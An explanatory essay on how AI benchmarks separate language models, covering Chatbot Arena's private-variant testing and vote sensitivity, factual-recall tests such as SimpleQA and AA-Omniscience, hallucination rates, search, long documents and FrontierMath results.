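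Publishing only the best of several scores overstates how good a model is, even if the models are identical, because each score includes some luck and the highest usually belongs to a lucky variant. With 10 equal models, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, and with 50 it is about 2.2. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

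Arena replied that the intervals around those two scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues found large gains in their simulations but reported them inconsistently, as about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena objected that the gain depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a developer who tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Luck alone would produce an advantage of about that size. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is roughly 6 points, so the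 best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

Arena is probably right that new votes correct for luck, but they do not correct for real differences in how much voters like the variants. A developer who tests 27 variants with different tones can find the one voters like best, and it will keep its lead however many people vote. Arena considers such testing a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if "best" means most popular with Arena's users, but the most popular variant may not be the most capable.

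Private testing also gives developers access to users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable parameters together received 29.7%. Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of the total and that the paper had put their share at 8.8%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, since the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the other downloadable models brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

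These prompts are useful to developers because some of them recur. Among 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of the prompts in a typical month were duplicates or near-duplicates. About 7% of the prompts from December appeared again word for word in January. Most of the prompts in the test are still new, but a developer with last month's prompts has a good idea of what next month's will be like.

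To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. They used GPT-4o to judge each reply against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
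| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena pointed out that this test used no human votes, so it can't show how much the training would raise a model's rating on the site. The flat MMLU scores also don't prove that the gains were superficial, because MMLU mainly tests knowledge, which fine-tuning seldom adds. The model may have become better at following the kinds of instructions that Arena's users write. Still, as in the imitation study, a judge found the replies far more appealing while the knowledge score did not rise.

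Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, and to label the models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the published score would be provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on private variants and the publication of every score.

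### How two votes changed the leader

A ranking based on tens of thousands of votes can depend on very few of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings to confirm that the leader changed.

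Removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, or 0.003%, was enough to move one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have an outsized effect on a Bradley-Terry rating. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, one loss lowers its rating as much as 19 wins raise it.

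In *Study* (2026), MIT's news article about the research, senior researcher Tamara Broderick suggests that some influential voters may have misclicked or not paid attention. But a ranking can be this sensitive even when every result is correct, because a few results will decide which of two almost level competitors comes first. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on professional basketball and found that removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

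The result shows that first place can be fragile, but not that the whole ranking is arbitrary. The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, and removing two votes would not have moved the model in 43rd place to the top. The researchers also deliberately chose the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, whereas removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing.

MT-bench, a smaller evaluation with 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the better questions and the experts' judgement explain this. But the leader was also fairly stable when a language model did the judging, where changing it required removing 40 of 2,400 judgements, or 1.7%. The questions, or a wider gap between the top two models, may therefore matter more than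 the experts. The researchers recommend that arenas ask voters how confident they are, filter out prompts that reveal little and send specialised prompts to people who can judge them.

### Arena as a business

Arena now makes its money by selling AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. It introduced this service in September 2025, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). By June 2026, users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, and the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October 2026, Arena raised $200 million from investors at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

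Arena therefore ranks models made by some of its own customers. This gives it a reason to keep those companies satisfied, but its business also depends on people trusting the rankings. Neither article describes a case in which payment affected a model's position. Besides users' preferences, Arena now measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out tasks such as coding and document analysis.

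## Questions that test factual recall

The question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" has one correct answer, Michio Sugeno. A model that gives any other name is wrong, however well it writes, so the score doesn't depend on what a voter likes and notices, as an arena vote does. Questions like this are the simplest test of the third premise, that models differ in how often they correctly answer questions with checkable answers.

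### Why recall questions are hard to bluff

A good recall question has one short answer that nobody can reasonably dispute. In the SimpleQA paper, Wei and colleagues give the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met. "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so the question has to specify "which city" or "which company".

The grader then checks only for that answer and gives no credit for tone, layout, length or hedging. For the question about the Dutch World Cup scorer, a reply is marked wrong if it names both Wout Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk, or if it names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too.

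Guessing rarely works, because the model has no options to choose from. To answer one SimpleQA question, a model must give the day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. If it could only narrow his birth to a 50-year period, it would have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of guessing the date.

Testers can also make recall questions harder by choosing more obscure facts. Larger models generally store more facts, so testers can keep finding questions that some models answer and others don't. They have no comparable way to make a test of fluency harder once every model writes well.

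### SimpleQA and its successors

OpenAI released SimpleQA at the end of October 2024. For each question they proposed, the company's question writers saw four answers, nearly always from versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. The right answer also had to be one that wouldn't change over time and was publicly known by the end of 2023, so that models trained on later data would have no advantage.

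A second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed, which left 4,326 questions. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of them. From the disagreements, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Some were ambiguous, and others asked about facts on which reputable sources conflict, such as the date Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

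A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers checked 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with two of the grades. The first results are now mainly of historical interest, but they illustrate the premise well.

| Model (2024) | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
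| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both answered 99% of the questions, so someone who didn't check the answers couldn't tell the models apart by whether they answered. A right answer was evidence for GPT-4o, which was 4.4 times as likely to give one. On 20 questions, GPT-4o would get about eight right and GPT-4o mini about two.

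Because the test's writers threw out questions that were easy for GPT-4, the test could have been unfairly hard for OpenAI's models. The Claude models did no better, which suggests that the questions were hard in general.

SimpleQA also had too many questions of the same kind. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 were about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that a third of all the answers were dates. A model that was bad at dates would have scored lower than it deserved. The researchers, who work at Google, cut the test to 1,000 questions. They kept only one question per source, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and dropped or corrected questions whose sources disagreed. They also removed about 800 questions because the websites with the answers restrict AI companies' use of their pages.

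Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model the researchers tested, had an F1 score of 55.1 on the original test and 55.6 on the new one. F1 averages the share of all questions the model got right and the share it got right among those it attempted. The two scores are close partly by coincidence, because the changes to the test offset each other. Correcting the answers and accepting a range for numbers raised the score to 58.4, and removing the questions that several leading models all got right then lowered it. The faults in SimpleQA therefore changed this model's overall score by only about three points, but an error of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar models.

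Leading models have since improved. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Another successor provides some of the clearest evidence for the third premise. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, wrote 2,104 recall questions on subjects that many people ask about, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which almost all developers are thought to train on. The researchers included a question only if five strong models with downloadable parameters all got it wrong, and they have kept half of the questions secret.

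Google tested 15 of its own, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's models, all of which write fluently. Scores ranged from 16% to 76%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first. Its lead deserves a little caution, because Google ran the study and used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to draft the expected answers and to grade the replies. However, human checkers verified the answers, and grading by a panel of models from three companies gave the same ranking. Scores also differed widely between models from the same company. GPT-5 got 56% and GPT-5 mini 16%, while Grok 4 got 59% and Grok 4 Fast 16%.

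### AA-Omniscience

Most recall tests report the percentage of right answers, which treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" as equally bad. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, introduced a test that distinguishes between the two.

AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system drafted the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or deleted any that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last edited.

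Models answer without search or documents. Their instructions say that they should answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the replies into four groups. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" is not attempted.

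If c is the number of correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is based only on the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not on all the questions it was asked. A rate of 80% means the model gave a wrong answer to 80% of those questions and declined or was partly right on the rest. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is positive only if the model gives more right answers than wrong ones.

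At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, both 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. By these figures, GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions wrong, for a net score of about −10, while Grok 4 had about as many right as wrong. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. The best was Claude 4.1 Opus, at 4.8. It got slightly fewer questions right (36%) than GPT-5 and Grok 4 but declined to answer more of those it didn't know.

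The overall score also does not show differences between subjects. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Models that scored high on tests of general ability did not always get a high net score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than several newer models that beat it on most other tests.

Within a year, the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 67%, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become saturated. Most models have lower net scores on the new version because it leaves out questions they had been getting right, so scores from before October can't be compared directly with later ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard as of 1 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Carbon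 the best net score (54) and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions, which developers can see, than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. Training on the published questions therefore can't explain the results for models in general. The comparison would not detect a leak of the private questions, or a way of preparing that helped equally with both sets.

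### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, with no partly correct answers. A third model, which declines everything, is included for comparison.

| | Model A | Model B | A model that declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Wrong | 360 | 80 | 0 |
| Declined | 40 | 320 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate | 360/400 = 90% | 80/400 = 20% | 0% |
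| Net score | 24 | 52 | 0 |

A and B have the same accuracy, but a user can rely on B's answers much more. They are right 88% of the time (600 out of 680), compared with 62.5% for A's (600 out of 960).

Real models can differ almost this much. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis reported accuracies of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but net scores of 16 and 33. Accuracy alone doesn't show the improvement, but together the two measures imply that wrong answers fell from about 40% of the questions to about 22%, and the hallucination rate from roughly 91% to 49%.

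A chat would hide the difference between A and B, and might even lead a user to rank them in the wrong order. If the user asks ten questions of this difficulty, A will answer nine or ten and B about seven. A's false answers read like its true ones, so A seems more knowledgeable to a user who doesn't check. The user may also penalize refusals, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers did. Many users also ask easier questions, which both models can answer. The models behave differently only on questions they can't answer correctly, and a short chat about familiar subjects may include none.

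A user who checked the answers would quickly recognise A. A gets 36% of the questions wrong and B gets 8% wrong, so each error the user catches multiplies the odds that the answers came from A rather than B by 4.5.

The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. This is a reasonable default, but it won't suit every use. Wei and colleagues suggested that users choose their own penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a model needs to be right on more than 90% of the questions it attempts to have a positive score. B falls just short of that at 88%, and A is far below it.

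The choice of penalty for wrong answers matters most when the more accurate model also declines fewer questions. On Cheng and colleagues' recall questions, OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% right and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 got 55.7% right and declined 13.3%. o3 therefore had 1.3 points more right answers but about 10 points more wrong ones. It is the better choice only for someone who would penalize a wrong answer by less than about an eighth of the credit for a right one.

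### What declining reveals about knowledge

Two models can have the same low accuracy for different reasons. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both scored 16% on Cheng and colleagues' questions, but GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of them and Grok 4 Fast declined 14%. On the questions they attempted, GPT-5 mini was right half the time and Grok 4 Fast less than a fifth of the time. GPT-5 mini probably attempted the questions that were easiest for it, so this comparison overstates its advantage, but most of its failures were still declined questions, while most of Grok 4 Fast's were wrong answers.

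Testers can measure stored knowledge separately from caution by asking models to guess. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that when it gave models only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026, it began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining to answer fell from 15% to less than 1%. Epoch AI then retired its older scores because much of the variation between models had come from their willingness to answer.

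Epoch AI's instruction is the opposite of Artificial Analysis's. Asking for a guess better measures what a model has stored, while asking for caution better shows whether a user can trust the answers, although it also partly tests how well the model follows the instruction.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well models can tell which of their answers are doubtful, by asking several models to state their confidence as a percentage. The models were consistently overconfident, but they were right more often when they stated higher confidence. The researchers also asked each model the same question 100 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely it was to be right, since a model that invents a date will often invent a different one next time.

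Declining to answer is a separate skill from knowing the answer, and small models can be good at it. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names, with the option to answer "NA" for unknown species. The models described between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species as if they were real. gpt-5-nano did best, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-5. Because none of the microbes existed, a program that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score. Shortly before the change to v1.1, the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 1%, achieved by the tiny MiniCPM5-1B. A low hallucination rate is only impressive in a model that also gets many questions right.

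Researchers define hallucination differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to text that conflicts with the model's training data or with what the user has supplied. Suppose a model trained before the 2024 Olympics names Tokyo as the latest host city of the Summer Games. Its answer is out of date, but it isn't a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. Artificial Analysis counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, including any that a model learned from an unreliable website. This count is more useful to someone relying on the answer, but it doesn't identify the cause of the error.

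### When the model can search

Many chat assistants can now search the web, so it may not matter how many facts they have stored. Cheng and colleagues found support for this objection when they gave the same 15 models a shared search tool and a different set of questions, chosen to be hard to answer without search.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
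| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

The models rank very differently with search than from memory. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored near the bottom from memory, but with search both beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two tests use different questions, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure the benefit of searching. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.5, or about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro, which leads on both, so recall scores would have been little help in choosing a model to look things up.

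Jackson and colleagues reply that a model needs knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that has never learned the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and give an answer about something else. Searching also takes time and money, and some products don't allow it.

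A model also has to identify when it needs to search. If it confidently recalls the wrong year for a treaty, it may not look the year up. Caution may matter more here than knowing many facts. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had a low accuracy (16%) but also a low hallucination rate (26%), could work well with search tools because they are less likely to answer when they should look something up.

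These arguments are sensible but rest on examples, and the results for GPT-5 mini suggest that a capable model can search well without storing many facts. However, the questions it was given were complete and precise, so it didn't have to work out what a user meant by an unexplained abbreviation. Stored knowledge may matter more when requests are vague, but Cheng and colleagues' test can't measure how much more.

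The objection therefore limits the uses of recall scores, but they still differ sharply between models and matter directly when a model works from memory. When a model can search, a recall score is a poor substitute for testing it with the search tool it will use.

### Short answers and long ones

Each question in a recall test calls for one fact, but people often ask chat assistants for explanations that contain many. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on short answers also do well on long ones.

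Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (October 2025), using 3,000 facts about 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed. They asked 16 models about each fact separately, then asked for all five facts about a topic in one longer reply. For example, a model might have to give the dates of a war on their own and then again as part of an account of the war.

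Nearly every model was either right in both formats or wrong in both on 73% to 78% of the facts. This is well above chance. If a model got 40% of the facts right in each format and the two results were unrelated, they would match on 52% of the facts. But every model got more facts wrong in both formats than right in both. In the most extreme case, if the overall agreement was 75%, the model was right in both formats on about 12% of the facts and wrong in both on 63%.

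When only one of the two answers was correct, it was usually the short one. In those cases the model had evidently stored the fact but failed to produce it when asked for several things at once. Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

Errors also tended to occur together. After three wrong answers in a row, a model got the next fact right 24% of the time, and after four right answers, 57% of the time. The researchers interpret this as momentum, with each mistake making the next more likely. Topic popularity could be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, since a model that has just given four correct facts is probably writing about a popular topic and would be likely to know the fifth anyway.

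Some of the disagreement between formats is probably due to grading. Another language model judged the answers, and it disagreed with a human checker on 8% of the short ones and 5.2% of the long ones. If those errors were independent, about 12% of facts would appear to have different results in the two formats even if the tested model were perfectly consistent. The observed figure was 22% to 27%, so grading errors could explain a good part of the inconsistency, but not all of it.

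The models were also small, with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Agreement didn't improve with size within this range, but the leading models are far larger and may lose less accuracy in long replies. For comparing models, the drop in accuracy also matters less than whether their ranking stays the same. If all of them lose about ten points, a short test will still rank them correctly, though it will overstate their accuracy in ordinary use.

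Scores on short recall questions are a much worse guide to how well a model writes long answers based on a document. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tests, models had to write long replies using only a text supplied with the request. GPT-5 mini succeeded on 58% of these tasks and o3 on 36%, although o3 had answered more than three times as many recall questions correctly. A better test for someone who needs contracts summarised is to have the model summarise a few and check the summaries against the originals.

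## Questions that need several steps or a search

Answering a recall question takes one step, but solving a mathematics problem, repairing a program or finding an obscure document takes many, and one mistake can make the final result wrong. Such tasks can therefore reveal differences between models that are almost equally reliable on any single step.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the steps are independent. The chance that it gets all of them right is

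P(success) = pⁿ

The table applies this to a weaker model that gets 95% of steps right and a stronger one that gets 99% right.

| Steps in the task | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 500 | almost never | 0.7% |

Someone who sees one step from each model will usually see two correct replies that look alike. Even a checked right answer to a single step has a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 in favour of the stronger model. A wrong step multiplies the odds that the model is the weaker one by 5, but the weaker model makes such a mistake only once in 20 steps. It fails four in ten of the ten-step tasks, and each failure multiplies those odds by 4.2. A tester could learn at least as much by checking the ten steps separately, but the long task needs only one check, of the final answer. At 500 steps both models nearly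 always fail, so a tester can't tell them apart.

Real steps are rarely independent, because a model that misreads a problem may get every later step wrong. On ten-step tasks, a model that gets 95% of steps right could complete anywhere from 50% of tasks, if no task contained more than one mistake, to 95%, if all its mistakes fell in the same 5% of tasks. At 99% per step, the range is 90% to 99%. The upper limits are the same however long the tasks are. Ul Islam and colleagues found that factual errors tend to occur together, and where they do, the formula is too pessimistic.

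Models can also notice and fix their mistakes. If a model fixes a share r of its errors, its effective reliability per step becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). The weaker model, at 95%, would need to fix four fifths of its mistakes to match a 99% reliable model that fixes none. Single-step tests can miss this ability because the model never gets to return to an earlier step. So the formula explains why long tasks can magnify small differences, but it is a poor way to predict a particular model's score.

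Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related effect in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their benchmark has 544 easy prompts in families of four similar versions. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and related versions, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, so the spread between them grew from 2 points to about 12.

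No answer in these tasks depends on an earlier one, as it would in a chain, but requiring repeated success widens the gaps between models in the same way. Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the failure rates don't apply to easy tasks in general.

### Two-hop questions

Researchers call a question that takes two steps a two-hop question. To answer "In what year was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", a model has to identify Mary Shelley and then recall that she was born in 1797. A tester can also ask separately who wrote *Frankenstein* and when Mary Shelley was born. If a model answers both correctly but gets the two-hop question wrong, it knew both facts and failed to combine them.

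Press and colleagues documented this failure in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on facts about celebrities and other encyclopedic knowledge, and found that the models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall one at a time. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples on which a model gets both steps right but the combination wrong.

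GPT-3 is long out of date, but the 2025 study found the gap in newer models too. Its tasks included giving the birth year of a book's author, naming the capital of the country where a park is, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompts paired inputs directly with outputs, such as a book title with a year, so the models had to work out the middle step internally.

The task is easier for a model that first writes "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*", because the name is then part of the text it is continuing and only the second hop remains. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) compared written reasoning with several methods for training models to reason without writing out their steps. A new method, Thinking States, did about as well as written reasoning on two-hop questions. It beat the other methods by more than 20% when the training data contained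 the facts needed, and by 7% in another version of the test. Most of the methods without written reasoning therefore did worse, but the result for Thinking States suggests that this loss is avoidable.

A two-hop score depends on whether the model may write before it answers. A tester who requires one-word replies may rank models differently from one who lets them reason first. The score also depends on how famous the subject is. Many pages about *Frankenstein* give Shelley's dates, so a model could have learned to link the title directly with 1797. Facts that seldom appear together better test whether a model can combine them, but the model must also know both facts, so the question is partly a test of recall.

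### Questions that require a search

A test of searching needs questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A question writer can produce them by working backwards from the answer. For example, the writer might pick a little-known novelist and ask for the author who trained as a vet, published one novel in the 1930s and has a street named after her in a port town. No single search matches all the clues, so a solver has to find candidates, rule most of them out and try again. Checking a proposed name against the answer key takes a moment.

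BrowseComp, the best-known benchmark of this kind, separated models clearly in late 2025. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects published results, lists November 2025 scores of 68.9% for ChatGPT agent, 54.9% for GPT-5 and 49.7% for o3. By September 2026, four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic all scored between 87.4% and 91.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

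That range of about 4 points is narrower than the uncertainty in one model's score. In August 2026, OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, measured Claude Opus 5 at 89.0% on BrowseComp, with a 95% interval from 86.2% to 91.3%. The same model's score also changed when OpenRouter varied the search provider and the number of searches allowed. A BrowseComp score therefore describes a model together with its search tool, so developers who use different tools are giving their models different tests.

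### Questions about long documents

Other tests supply the documents and require the model to find and combine the relevant information. Artificial Analysis's Long Context Reasoning benchmark, AA-LCR, has 100 questions about sets of real documents. A set averages about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The model can't copy the answer from any one passage. It might have to compare financial figures across several companies' reports, or trace a party through a series of legal documents.

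When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported scores ranging from 14.0% for LG's Exaone 4.0 32B to 69.3% for o3. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, outscored the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, so models that were better at reasoning problems were not always better with long documents.

The top scores on this test have since moved closer together too. The three highest in Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a revised version of the test, are 88.7%, 88.3% and 86.3%. Because the test has only 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of at least 6 points, so their order could easily be chance. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now labels the benchmark "Legacy", along with MMLU-Pro and the original version of Humanity's Last Exam.

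Requiring more of each answer makes a document test harder. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDP.pdf, a test of 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. Graders use 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and a reply passes only if it meets all of its criteria, so the chance of failure compounds across them. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 95% of them would pass 51% of the tasks, and one that met 99% would pass 88%.

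Results on long medical records show how much a stricter rule can change a score. Artificial Analysis gives the three best models between 96.7% and 98.9% on accuracy alone. Its main score also requires a complete reply with no claim that contradicts the record, and one leading model got 61.1% on that measure.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Within about a year, BrowseComp and AA-LCR both became much less useful for telling the leading models apart, as did one of the hardest mathematics tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes FrontierMath's problems as original work by expert mathematicians. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days. Tier 4, the most difficult level, consists of research-level mathematics.

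The best score when FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the technology news site QbitAI. The test was then too hard to rank models well, because 5% of its 48 problems is only two or three. Later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro had solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and QbitAI reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

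The test itself changed during this period. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The following month it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If a third of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. Part of the jump from 38% to 97.6% therefore probably comes from the corrections. But they can't explain all of it, because GPT-6 Astra still had to solve almost every problem in the corrected set.

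OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so its models might have had an advantage. Epoch AI tested this for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that access raised that model's score.

Like MMLU, Tier 4 can still separate some models even though the best one has saturated it. In OpenAI's comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% on the corrected Tier 4, 24 points behind GPT-6 Astra. With about 40 problems, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The 10-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 is less certain, since its margin of error is about 11 points.

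### What still separated leading models in late 2026

The scores below all come from OpenAI's September announcement. A dash means that OpenAI gave no score.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 91.5% | 87.4% | – | 90.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
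| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 21.4% | 52.6% | 30.0% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 17.4% | 31.4% | 26.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 57.2% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 63.6% |

The models differ most on Terminal-Bench Science and AutomationBench, which both consist of long practical tasks. In Terminal-Bench Science, a model carries out research work by typing commands into a computer, and it passes a task only if its result passes every check. In AutomationBench, a model carries out office workflows across several simulated business applications, such as email and customer records.

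GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, are 1.4 points apart on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 42 points apart on Terminal-Bench Science. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 are 1.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond and 31 points apart on Terminal-Bench Science. Small differences in reliability per step can compound into gaps this large. If every research task had 50 independent steps, GPT-5.6 Sol's 22.4% would correspond to 97.1% reliability per step and GPT-6 Astra's 64.6% to 99.1%. But GPQA Diamond leaves little room above 95% for a better model to score higher. It also requires no work in a terminal, so the newer models may have improved more at using computers.

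The benchmark has only 70 tasks, so even the 12-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could be due to chance. OpenAI also chose which benchmarks to include when it announced its own model.

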